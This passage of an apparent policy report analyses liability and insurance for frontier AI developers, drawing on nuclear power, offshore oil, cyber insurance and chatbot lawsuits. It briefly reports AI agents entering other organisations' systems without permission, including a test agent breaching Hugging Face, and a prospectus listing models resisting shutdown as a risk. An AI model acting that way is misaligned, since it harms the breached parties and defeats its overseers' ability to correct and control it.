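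The effects of compulsory insurance depend heavily on its design, as the case of underground fuel tanks shows. Their owners must prove that they can pay for leaks. Many states set up public funds to help them, which usually charged careful and careless owners the same. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, argue that compulsory insurance can work where fines and safety rules do not, because small owners escape fines through bankruptcy and regulators cannot inspect every tank.

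Michigan closed its public fund for leaks from underground fuel tanks, so owners had to buy private insurance, which charged more for riskier tanks. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) found that leaks then fell by more than 20%. Shavell's analysis predicts this result when insurers can observe precautions. An insurer can easily check a tank's age and whether it has a leak detector. A frontier developer's precautions would be much harder to assess, and the insurer would not have data on thousands of past accidents to set the premium.

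### Laboratory experiments

Field studies rarely observe care directly. In a laboratory, researchers can set the probability of an accident, the size of the harm and the participants' assets, and record exactly how much each participant spends on safety. *Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (Angelova, Armantier, Attanasi and Hiriart, 2014) compared strict liability, negligence and no liability in an experiment where participants played a firm that could invest to make an environmental disaster less likely. The experiment also varied whether the firm could pay for all the harm.

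In the experiment, strict liability and negligence were equally effective, and both led to more investment in safety than no liability. But liability made much less difference than theory predicted, mainly because many participants invested in safety even when they owed nothing for accidents. Limited assets did not reduce investment, which is consistent with the theory of judgment-proof injurers because it predicted no difference for the sums used.

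An experiment of this kind can show whether people understand the incentives a rule gives them and respond as a model predicts. It is less informative about how large companies behave. People who spend their own money to protect a stranger may act differently when they are managers who answer to shareholders and compete with rivals. Participants also risk only small amounts, so the experiment cannot reproduce the prospect of losing a company. The results cannot show how high a legislature should set a safety standard for AI, because the researchers choose the probabilities that a real regulator would have to estimate.

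### What carries over to frontier AI

All the field studies depend on harms that happen often enough to count, and catastrophes are too rare for that. Suppose five frontier developers each have a 1% chance per year of causing one, so that one happens every 20 years on average. If a new law halved that chance, a conventional statistical test would need about 1,000 years of data from before the law, covering about 50 catastrophes, and another 1,000 years from after it to be reasonably sure of detecting the improvement. If the same developers' models contributed to 500 frauds a year, a halving would be obvious within months.

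The small number of frontier developers is a further obstacle. Galasso and Luo studied 45 companies and more than 2,000 product categories, and the Texas rule covered thousands of oil and gas producers. Most frontier developers also sell the same models throughout the United States. If one state ended liability for approved models, they would probably not build a less careful version for that state, so researchers could not use the other states as a comparison group. A federal law would leave no American comparison group.

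The evidence is still useful for ordinary harms, such as fraud, privacy breaches and bad medical advice. Regulated firms respond to liability, as the increase in emissions after *Bestfoods* shows, and they respond more when they have assets to lose. Liability is likely to add more to an approval that checks only a few risks than to one based on extensive testing. An AI regulator could strengthen liability by publishing incident reports, or weaken it by keeping them confidential. Keeping liability is also likely to have some drawbacks, including delays to new products during lawsuits.

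The studies provide much weaker evidence about catastrophic harms. A Texas bond works because someone can afford to pay for an abandoned well, and the parent companies in *Bestfoods* could often afford to clean up contaminated land. None of the studies covers firms whose worst accident would cost many times more than they and their insurers could pay. The smaller response of poorly capitalised device firms suggests that liability would have less effect on such firms. None of the studies shows how much less, or whether a developer that took more care to avoid ordinary lawsuits would also be less likely to cause a catastrophe.

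## Case histories of nuclear power and offshore oil

An accident at a nuclear plant or a deepwater oil well can do more damage than most companies could pay for. The American government knew this when it licensed both industries, and it limited what operators in each would owe after an accident. Such accidents are too rare for statistical comparisons, but the history of each industry shows how courts, insurers and Congress treated a risk the government had approved after it led to an accident.

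### The Price-Anderson Act

In the 1950s, private companies told Congress that they would withdraw from nuclear power unless it limited their liability. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Its original terms, as the U.S. Supreme Court described them in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp* (1984), let regulators require an operator to buy up to $60 million of private insurance. The government would cover the next $500 million of liability, and nobody would owe anything beyond the total of $560 million.

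Nuclear operators now provide nearly all the money for accident compensation. Each plant site carries $500 million of private insurance, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of every large reactor in the country share the excess equally (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Their payments are called retrospective premiums because they are due only after an accident.

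| Layer | Who pays | Amount available |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The site's insurers | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | Owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme, up to $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge of up to 5% | The same owners, up to $7.9 million per reactor | About $750 million |
| Anything more | Congress decides whether to provide further relief | No fixed amount |

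The operators' liability is therefore limited to about $16.3 billion per accident. The Act was due to expire at the end of 2025, but in 2024 Congress extended it to the end of 2065. According to Morgan Lewis' *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* (2024), the renewal also raised coverage for Energy Department contractors' accidents abroad from $500 million to $2 billion.

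Retrospective premiums give an operator little reason to take more care. If a company with one reactor causes $15 billion of damage to the public, it pays about $153 million, or 1%. Another company whose one reactor had no part in the accident pays the same amount. The company that caused the accident would also lose its own plant, which may worry it more. But because owners pay for each other's disasters, each has a reason to make sure that the rest of the industry is careful.

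No large accident has tested this arrangement. The worst accident at an American commercial plant was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the $140 million then available in the first layer, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003. No accident has yet required retrospective premiums.

### The 1986 safety goals

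In 1986, the NRC quantified the risk it considered acceptable. For an average person living near a nuclear plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. The risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. If one person in 2,000 dies in an accident each year and one in 500 dies of cancer, the goals allow a yearly risk of one in two million for prompt death and one in 500,000 for fatal cancer.

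This is an unusually explicit approved risk level, but its legal force is limited. An NRC staff paper notes that the policy statement was not a regulation. The statement mainly influenced the analysis the agency uses to decide whether existing plants must add safety equipment. Once an agency has set a safety goal, it will find it harder to justify an expensive requirement for plants that already meet it.

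The goals also cover only deaths. The Fukushima accident of 2011 killed nobody through acute radiation sickness, yet compensation came to tens of billions of dollars. A plant could meet both goals and still pose a serious risk to its neighbours' homes and businesses. By Geistfeld's reasoning, approval based on such goals should not settle whether the operator did enough to protect property.

### What the liability cap is worth

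The liability cap is a subsidy because operators do not have to insure the damage above it. Nobody sells that insurance, so economists have to infer its price. *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1990) models the probability of losses of every size from the premiums that insurers charged for the first $160 million of cover and the NRC's estimate of the probability of a worst-case loss. It values the subsidy at $60 million per reactor per year before 1982, when the cap was $560 million.

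Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in a comment on *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, found that this estimate was between four and ten times too high because it was based on a misreading of the insurance contracts' terms. Their correction would reduce the $60 million figure to between $6 million and $15 million. The error has such a large effect because the method uses the price of covering small losses to estimate the cost of enormous ones.

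A rough calculation also favours the lower figures. Suppose the subsidy equals the expected damage above the cap, and an accident that exceeds the cap does $100 billion of uncovered damage. With 95 reactors, a subsidy of $60 million per reactor per year would then imply one such accident about every 18 years, while $6 million would imply one about every 175 years. The United States has had no such accident since commercial nuclear power began in the 1950s.

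The 1988 amendments raised the cap to about $7 billion, which left less damage uncovered. Heyes and Liston-Heyes's later study of the American and Canadian caps, *Capping Environmental Liability*, describes them as subsidies to nuclear power relative to other energy sources. The estimates therefore concern the activity level, since a subsidy can lead to more reactors than society would otherwise choose. They do not show how much more care operators would have taken under unlimited liability.

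### *Silkwood* and state tort law

A cap limits how much an operator owes, but it doesn't determine whether an operator that followed federal safety rules owes anything. The Supreme Court considered that question in *Silkwood*. Karen Silkwood was a laboratory analyst at a Kerr-McGee plant in Oklahoma that made plutonium fuel. In November 1974, monitors detected plutonium on her on three consecutive days, and a company team then found it in her apartment. She died in an unrelated car accident days later, and her father sued.

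Federal investigators found only one violation in the incident, a failure to record the dates of two urine samples. However, an NRC official testified that he did not think the company had kept exposures "as low as reasonably achievable", a separate duty under the federal rules. The jury awarded $505,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages.

The Supreme Court had held a year earlier that only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety. Kerr-McGee argued that a $10 million penalty under state law was a form of safety regulation, so federal law preempted it. The Court disagreed, five to four. The majority accepted that damages influence safety, but found that Congress had always assumed victims could sue under state law and had chosen "to tolerate whatever tension there was" between federal regulation and state liability. State awards could stand unless they irreconcilably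 conflicted with federal standards or frustrated the purposes of federal law.

Justice Blackmun pointed out in dissent that Congress had kept the states out of nuclear safety largely because they lacked the technical expertise. Yet the majority was letting a jury punish a company for not following procedures the jury considered adequate. Viscusi makes a similar objection to courts that judge product designs.

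*Silkwood* did not concern an operator under the Price-Anderson Act. The NRC did not require plutonium plants to carry the Act's insurance until 1977.

### What Congress changed in 1988

The Three Mile Island lawsuits led Congress to amend the Price-Anderson Act. Under a 1966 amendment, operators could be required to give up the defence that they were not at fault, which amounts to strict liability. But this applied only to an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", meaning an accident that the NRC found had caused a substantial release and substantial damage outside the plant. Three Mile Island did not qualify, so its victims had to prove negligence, and an appeals court held that they could not bring their claims in federal court.

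The 1988 amendments gave federal courts jurisdiction over claims from any nuclear incident, including lawsuits already under way, so that one court could hear all the cases from the same accident. Congress also created a federal claim, the public liability action, which takes its rules from the law of the state where the incident happened, "unless such law is inconsistent with" the Act's liability provisions.

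That clause does not mention compliance with safety rules. Under a state's ordinary negligence standard, a jury can require more care than the regulator did, and courts had to decide whether that standard was inconsistent with the Act.

In *O'Conner v. Commonwealth Edison Company* (1994), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that federal radiation dose limits were the only measure of a nuclear plant operator's duty. James O'Conner, a pipefitter, blamed his cataracts on radiation from a nuclear plant in Illinois. Illinois courts normally treat compliance with a regulation as evidence of care, not proof. The Seventh Circuit concluded that Illinois would make an exception for nuclear safety, where federal law preempts state rules. It added that even if Illinois would not, any other standard would upset the balance Congress had struck between protecting the public and encouraging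 private nuclear power.

The Seventh Circuit read *Silkwood* as preserving state remedies but not state safety standards. That reading is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's statement that Congress was willing to accept the regulatory effect of state negligence and strict liability rules. But O'Conner had a weak case under any standard, because his instruments recorded a dose of 45 millirems, less than one four-thousandth of the minimum that experts said could cause cataracts.

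### *In re TMI* and care beyond the limit

The Third Circuit's *In re TMI* (1995) involved more than 2,000 people who blamed their injuries on radiation from Three Mile Island. The court had already held that federal law set the duty of care, but the federal rules contained two kinds of standard. One set numerical limits, including a maximum annual public dose of 0.5 rem (a unit of radiation dose). The other required releases to be kept as low as reasonably achievable, considering technology, cost and public health.

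The trial judge had combined them into three levels. An operator that met the NRC's very low design targets would not be liable, and one that exceeded the numerical limits would be in breach. If releases fell between the two, victims could win by proving that the operator had not used its best efforts to reduce them.

The middle level would have rewarded operators for taking more care than the limits required, but the Third Circuit rejected it. The regulations stated that the design targets were not radiation protection standards. The judges also thought that juries would in effect apply a negligence standard plant by plant, so an operator acting in good faith could not know in advance what the law required. The NRC could still penalise an operator for failing to keep releases as low as reasonably achievable, but victims could not base a claim on that failure.

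When the dose limit defines due care, negligence liability gives an operator no reason to reduce exposure below it, even if the limit is out of date. In 1991, the NRC cut the public dose limit from 0.5 rem to 0.1 rem a year, following a recommendation that an international commission had made in 1977. An operator that exposed its neighbours to 0.4 rem in 1985 would have met its duty of care, even though that dose was four times the limit the NRC adopted in 1991.

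Even so, the ruling protects operators less in a serious accident than it may seem to. The dose limits concern how much radiation escapes, so an operator that followed every equipment and training rule but released too much radiation has still breached its duty. The Three Mile Island defendants admitted that radiation at the plant boundary had exceeded one of the limits, which was enough to establish breach. The victims still had to prove that radiation from the accident had caused their injuries.

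In 2002, testimony to the U.S. Senate reported that courts had generally adopted the federal dose limits even though the Act relies on state law. It suggested that Congress consider whether this exception was justified.

### The Oil Pollution Act and Deepwater Horizon

Congress chose a different rule for offshore oil. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which it passed after the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill, makes the operator of an offshore well strictly liable. The operator must pay the full cleanup cost, but the Act originally capped the operator's liability for other damage, such as fishermen's lost income, at $75 million. The cap does not apply if the operator or its contractors cause the spill through gross negligence, wilful misconduct or breach of a federal safety, construction or operating rule. A savings clause lets states impose additional liability.

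The cap rewards compliance but does little to encourage extra care. Suppose a spill would cost $2 billion to clean up and do $10 billion of other damage. A $5 million precaution that no rule requires would lower the chance of the spill by 0.1 percentage points, reducing expected harm by $12 million. An operator sure of keeping the cap would not take the precaution, because it would save only about $2.1 million in expected costs, but an operator that expected to lose the cap would take it to save the full $12 million.

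In practice, operators cannot be sure of keeping their liability cap. Federal rules require them to take the precautions necessary to keep a well under control at all times, so a blowout is itself evidence that they broke those rules.

On 20 April 2010, a blowout at BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico destroyed the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig and killed 11 people. Oil flowed for 87 days. Under political pressure, BP agreed that June to set up a $20 billion compensation fund, and it later waived the cap on its liability. In 2014, a federal judge found that BP had been grossly negligent, so it would have lost the cap anyway. BP settled federal, state and local government claims for about $20.8 billion, and by 2018 it put its total costs at around $65 billion.

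Victims recovered far more than the $75 million liability cap because BP was at fault and rich. A small operator would have gone bankrupt. Texas addressed this problem on land by requiring oil and gas producers to obtain bonds. After the spill, the House of Representatives voted to abolish the cap, but the Senate did not. Regulators have since raised it only for inflation, to about $167.8 million in 2023.

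The Minerals Management Service, which both regulated safety and collected oil revenue for the government, had approved much of what went wrong. BP submitted its plan for temporarily closing the well, and the agency approved it the same day. The agency's rules did not require the pressure test that should have revealed the leak. BP's team ran the test anyway but misread the results, according to the national commission that investigated the spill.

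BP had enough assets to expect to pay for most of the harm, so liability should have encouraged it to take extra care. BP still took too little care, perhaps because it underestimated the risk, like the optimistic developer in Guerreiro and colleagues' model. A single disaster cannot show how many others liability prevented.

### Who monitors and who pays

| | Nuclear power | Offshore oil |
|---|---|---|
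| Monitors | NRC, insurers and an industry body | Mainly the federal regulator |
| Cap on damages | About $16.3 billion, shared by all operators | About $167.8 million, plus unlimited cleanup costs |
| Effect of breaking a safety rule | Victims can prove breach of duty, but the cap remains | The operator loses the cap |
| Who bears losses above the cap | Victims, unless Congress helps | A federal trust fund up to a limit, then victims |
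| Legal reward for exceeding the approved level | Little after *In re TMI* | Little if the operator is sure to keep the cap |

Nuclear operators have closer private supervision. After Three Mile Island, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect plants and share good practice. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) reports that INPO once told a utility's board and the NRC that the utility's two top executives had ignored warnings, which led to their dismissal. Some of the pressure to exceed federal requirements therefore comes from other operators and insurers, not from tort law.

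The commission on the Gulf spill recommended a similar body for offshore drilling. Oil companies had less reason to police one another, because the law did not make them pay for a rival's spill. They did suffer when the government suspended deepwater drilling for several months after the Gulf spill, but a company cannot know in advance that a competitor's accident will cost it anything.

### Trout's proposal for AI

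Trout wants to adapt the nuclear system to frontier AI. Developers would be strictly liable, up to a cap, for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause or could easily have caused catastrophic losses. Legislators might define these by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the kind of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target. Liability would be exclusive, so victims could sue the developer but not its customers. Developers would have to insure against this liability.

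A cap on liability would normally weaken incentives. Trout argues that bankruptcy already limits what a developer can lose, so a cap set well above its assets, together with compulsory insurance, would increase the amount at stake. He suggests that raising a cap far above about $200 billion would reduce AI development without producing more care. He also expects insurance to restrain the most optimistic developers, because their premiums would be based on someone else's estimate of the risk.

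That depends on insurers being able to judge the risk. Insurers often avoid funding safety research or offering detailed advice, because competitors and customers can benefit without paying for it. Trout thinks catastrophic AI risk would be different, because insurers would have to pool their money to offer enough cover, as they do for nuclear plants, and so would have no competitors to exploit their research. He expects that, without data on past disasters, they would study how accidents could happen, inspect developers and lobby for stricter regulation. He does not claim that this could fully replace regulation, and he would have the government cover risks that nobody can insure.

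Nuclear power is a weaker precedent for funding than the proposal implies. Private insurers provide only $500 million of the $16.3 billion in coverage under the Price-Anderson Act, or about 3%. The owners of 95 reactors have promised to pay the rest after an accident. If five frontier developers made the same kind of promise, each would have to contribute $40 billion to reach a total of $200 billion.

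It is also hard to tell how much insurance contributed to nuclear safety. After Three Mile Island, the NRC became stricter, INPO and insurers inspected plants, and operators feared that another accident would end public support for the industry. Trout cites researchers who consider INPO very effective, but its success also depended on the other pressures.

Kierans and colleagues compare AI with civilian nuclear power stations, where an accident can also exceed what ordinary compensation could cover. Critics object that nuclear weapons, unlike AI, involve centralised control and clear physical limits, but Kierans and colleagues reply that their comparison is with power stations rather than weapons. They acknowledge that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear than those of a reactor accident.

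This uncertainty makes the legal rules harder to copy. A court can use radiation measurements at the plant boundary to decide whether a nuclear operator breached its duty. There is no agreed measure of how dangerous an AI model is, so an agency would probably approve a list of precautions instead of setting a limit. If courts treated that list as the whole duty of care, a developer that completed it would owe nothing under negligence however much harm its model did. That would protect developers more than *In re TMI* protects nuclear operators, who are in breach once too much radiation escapes.

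Insurers would also need to know when a policy applies. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that parties may dispute what counts as an "AI incident" and how much coverage incidents of different severity require. A similar problem arose in nuclear power, where Congress reserved strict liability for extraordinary occurrences. Three Mile Island, the country's worst commercial reactor accident, fell outside the definition, and its victims spent years in court arguing about what they had to prove.

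## What frontier AI developers could be made to pay

No law like the Price-Anderson Act sets money aside for the victims of an AI accident. Their compensation would depend on the developer's assets and insurance, and on their chance of winning in court. These factors and the size of the harm determine the developer's expected payment in Shavell's model, *q·min{h, y}*. By late 2026, there was good evidence about one frontier developer's assets, some about the probability of a suit for ordinary harms, and very little about the size of the worst accidents.

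### Cash, revenue and valuation

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is still private, so most figures for it come from investors and unnamed sources.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation | About $1.5 trillion at its share sale | $852 billion earlier in 2026, with $1.25 trillion reportedly sought since |
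| Revenue | $33.2 billion from January to September 2026 | A reported $50 billion a year in October 2026 |
| Cash and short-term investments | About $237 billion after the share sale | Not public |
| Insurance for AI risks | The company warns that it may be too little | A reported $300 million in 2025 |

Victims could collect most easily from Anthropic's cash. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* quotes the prospectus as listing $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. In November, Anthropic sold 956 million shares at $83 each and raised another $26 billion privately, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The total is about $237 billion, before bankers' fees and anything the company earned or spent after June.

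Revenue is a poor guide to what a developer can pay, because most of it is spent running the business. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion but adjusted operating income of $1.6 billion. At that rate, it would need about three years of income to pay a $10 billion judgment.

A company's valuation can change quickly because it depends on what investors expect the company to earn. In early October 2026, prospective buyers thought Anthropic was worth up to $2 trillion. A month later, after a company briefing and a fall in technology shares, they were discussing $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion, as The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports. That was at least $700 billion below the earlier upper figure, although there had been no accident.

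A disaster could wipe out a developer's expected profits just as victims began to sue, because customers might leave and a government might order the developer to withdraw its model. Victims cannot make shareholders pay the company's debts. The company could raise money by selling new shares, but investors would pay only for what the business was still worth.

At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, Anthropic's business is worth about $1.26 trillion on top of its $237 billion in cash. If an accident wiped out four-fifths of the business's value, about $250 billion would remain. The company could then pay at most about $490 billion, which would be everything it had left. If the government closed the business for good, victims could collect only from the cash.

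Accident victims would also have to share that cash with other creditors. Anthropic has some $900 billion of commitments for computing power and data centres, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. In an American bankruptcy, accident victims normally rank equally with suppliers who hold no collateral. If victims were owed $500 billion and suppliers claimed $450 billion for broken contracts, $237 billion in cash would pay each group about 25 cents on the dollar.

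Google's parent, Alphabet, made a profit of more than $100 billion in 2025 and Meta made about $60 billion, mostly from advertising. Both companies would probably keep much of that income if they withdrew an AI model, so either could pay a large judgment over several years or borrow to pay it sooner. SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, also has businesses besides AI. Its share sale in June raised $85.7 billion, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026).

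A small laboratory may have little except the unspent money it has raised. Anthropic settled a copyright lawsuit by authors for $1.5 billion, and a laboratory with $500 million could pay only a third of that.

### What insurers will cover

Risk factors take up nearly a third of Anthropic's 335-page prospectus. The risks include its models resisting shutdown or helping people develop weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic also warns that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed what any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," could cover. It adds that it may be unable to buy insurance for some AI liabilities at a reasonable price, or at all, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

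Companies have a legal reason to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, since shareholders may sue over any they omit. But insurers describe the same gap in cover. The reinsurer Munich Re sells a policy that pays up to $50 million for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. The head of Testudo, a British AI insurer, says the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it.

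According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, the *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks and was considering setting aside investors' money for lawsuits. A second person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. Either way, the insurance on sale covers losses that the largest developers could pay themselves. The judgment-proof problem begins when losses exceed a developer's assets, and nobody sells these developers cover for losses that large.

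Insurers have also begun to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American market, published optional exclusions for generative AI. aicentral's *The coverage gap* explains that the broader form excludes both bodily injury and advertising claims, while a narrower one still covers physical harm. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

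Filing an exclusion only gives an insurer the option to use it. AIG told a regulator that it had no plans to apply its exclusions immediately. The insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers cover is still "silent", meaning the policy neither includes nor excludes it. The exclusions mostly concern businesses that use AI, but they could affect developers too. A victim who cannot collect from an uninsured business has more reason to sue the developer of the model it used, much as patients with jaw implants sued DuPont.

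Some cyber insurers, by contrast, now promise to cover security failures that AI causes. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) warns that a policy with a $5 million limit may pay only $500,000 on an AI claim. It may pay nothing if a company's own AI agent deletes the company's data, because the wording assumes that an intruder broke in.

Insurers can absorb one large loss more easily than thousands of losses with the same cause. An Aon executive has said the industry could bear a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not 10,000 claims caused by one AI provider's mistake. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. If their losses are independent, an insurer that covers them all expects to pay $100 million a year and will rarely pay more than $130 million. If they all depend on one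 AI model that fails once a century, the insurer's average yearly cost is the same, but it must be able to pay $10 billion at once.

### When insurers would make developers safer

Insurance tends to make firms less careful, an effect economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers' efforts to counter this effect, such as inspecting firms or refusing cover, outweigh the harm it does.

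Trout's first condition is that something already distorts the firm's incentives, which insurance could then correct. He finds several distortions in frontier AI. Developers may be unable to pay for the harm they cause, they are racing for market share, their safety research benefits rivals who did not pay for it, and many have optimistic founders. He expects insurance to do less about small risks and faulty products, because customers already punish companies for those.

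Insurers must also have the means and the motive to reduce losses. Those that compete for customers may charge too little for risk. Trout therefore favours a single specialised insurer for the few largest developers, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its policyholders. It would cover only the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. As in his earlier proposal, developers would have to buy the cover. They could not use a captive, an insurer owned by a single developer.

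Trout says this arrangement is unlikely to arise unless governments require it. In the existing market, by contrast, several insurers compete to sell small policies for ordinary losses. A mutual would also inspect its own owners. Like nuclear operators, each developer would want the others to be careful, but they might agree to overlook a danger they all accepted. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, but says it did not fund the research.

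Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are more sceptical in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), which draws its lessons from cybersecurity. Trout lists failures that sceptics of this kind of insurance have documented, including insurers that encouraged clients to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* makes the related criticism that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature, yet insurers never developed the means to verify clients' security, so they could price the risk but not reduce it.

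The record of cyber insurance is strong evidence against relying on today's AI insurance policies, which have similar weaknesses. It is weaker evidence against Trout's proposal, because an insurer with only five clients could examine each of them closely. But an insurer of AI catastrophes would have no past losses to learn from, while cyber insurers had many breaches.

### How courts have treated claims

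A developer whose chatbot harms an identifiable person now has a real chance of being sued, but it is much less clear whether the developer would lose. One of the first important cases was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, brought by the mother whose claim Frazier considered warranted. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed and treated the chatbot app as a product for claims about its design. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether they were liable.

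In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide say that ChatGPT guided him towards it. OpenAI denies responsibility (CBS News, *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death*). A San Francisco court is handling the case together with similar ones. There were 12 in June 2026 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026) and 33 by December (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

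Four of the first eight cases rely on negligence per se, alleging a breach of California's criminal law against aiding suicide.

*OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three lawsuits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a product and that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information. If courts widely accepted the second argument, victims of misuse would find it much harder to win, however careless the developer had been. Section 230, the 1996 law that largely protects websites from claims over what their users post, may help AI developers less because their models produce some of the content themselves.

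A developer's own rules can help the people who sue it. The parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT planned her withdrawal from her medication and that this led to her death. They point out in their complaint that OpenAI's public rulebook firmly forbids its models from reproducing copyrighted text but gives its guidance on medical advice less weight. They argue this shows the company knew how to build a stricter safeguard, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. No court has tested these allegations.

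State governments have begun to sue as well. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general announced separate lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and that private plaintiffs brought five more complaints at about the same time. State lawsuits make developers more likely to be sued for harms spread across many people, none of whom has lost enough to sue alone.

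The probability of a lawsuit varies greatly with the type of harm. Families may find a complete record of what a chatbot told a relative, but fraud victims usually have no such record. The FBI recorded $893 million in reported US losses from AI-enabled fraud in 2025, and developers will probably never face claims for most of it. Lawsuits alone are a misleading guide to the overall probability, because they leave out injuries that nobody sued over.

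### Agents that entered outside systems

Several times in 2026, AI agents entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. In one case, an agent that OpenAI was testing breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No claim or compensation payment over these incidents appears to have become public by early December 2026, although the Hugging Face case seems well suited to a lawsuit because the responsible company is known and rich, and the victim could afford lawyers.

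The breached organisations may have lost too little to justify a lawsuit, or may have preferred to settle privately with a company they do business with. Insurance might not have paid either. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* says it is far from clear whether existing cyber policies cover losses that an AI agent causes on its own initiative.

This kind of silence would weaken Weil's plan to charge developers for catastrophic risk after a near miss, because someone has to sue first. If victims in the earlier example sued after only one near miss in five, the developer would expect to pay $2 million in punitive damages instead of $10 million. A regulator can investigate the danger without waiting for a victim to come forward.

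### What share of the harm a developer would bear

The table shows the share of a harm that a developer would expect to pay under strict liability, assuming a 50% chance that it is sued. The 50% figure is not estimated from court records.

| Money victims could collect | $1 billion harm | $100 billion harm | $1 trillion harm | $10 trillion harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 25% | 0.25% | 0.025% | 0.0025% |
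| $50 billion | 50% | 25% | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| $237 billion | 50% | 50% | 12% | 1.2% |
| $500 billion | 50% | 50% | 25% | 2.5% |

A developer with $500 billion would therefore expect to pay half the cost of a $1 billion or $100 billion harm. It would pay for a precaution against either if each dollar prevented at least $2 of expected harm. For a $10 trillion catastrophe, each dollar would have to prevent at least $40 of expected harm. If a successful lawsuit were certain, the developer's expected share would double, to all of the $100 billion harm but only 5% of the $10 trillion one. Better evidence and easier lawsuits can thus greatly increase developers' incentive to prevent harms they can afford to pay for, but add very little incentive to prevent the largest catastrophes.

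The calculation treats the lawsuit as all or nothing. If half the victims always sued successfully, the developer would pay $500 billion after either a $1 trillion or a $10 trillion harm, which is 50% of the first and 5% of the second.

A developer's owners would also lose money if a catastrophe reduced the value of their company, even if nobody sued. For example, a developer worth $1.5 trillion might have a one-in-10,000 chance of causing the $10 trillion catastrophe, which would destroy $1 trillion of the company's value and leave $500 billion for victims to claim. A $100 million precaution that halved this chance would prevent $500 million of expected harm. It would save the owners $50 million in expected loss of value, four times the $12.5 million it would save them in expected damages. Together these savings are less than the precaution costs, so the owners would not buy it.

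### Which harms each developer could pay for

A small laboratory with $500 million could compensate people for individual injuries, but a single large class action could bankrupt it. Liability would give it little incentive to guard against anything worse.

Anthropic could pay for a $100 billion accident as long as it still held most of its cash. It raised much of that cash to buy computing power, so it will become less able to pay if it spends the cash faster than it earns more. OpenAI could probably pay claims of several billion dollars, but its ability to pay $100 billion might depend on whether investors would still fund it after the accident. Google and Meta could pay that much over time from their advertising profits.

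The largest AI developers seem able to pay for the ordinary harms their systems cause. The research firm Gartner estimates that deaths worldwide in which AI allegedly played some part could exceed 2,000 by the end of 2026, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic*. Even if 2,000 families each won $10 million, which is very unlikely, the total would be $20 billion, or about 8% of Anthropic's cash. Insurers that specialise in AI put the biggest developers' potential liabilities higher, at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, though they have an interest in making insurance seem necessary.

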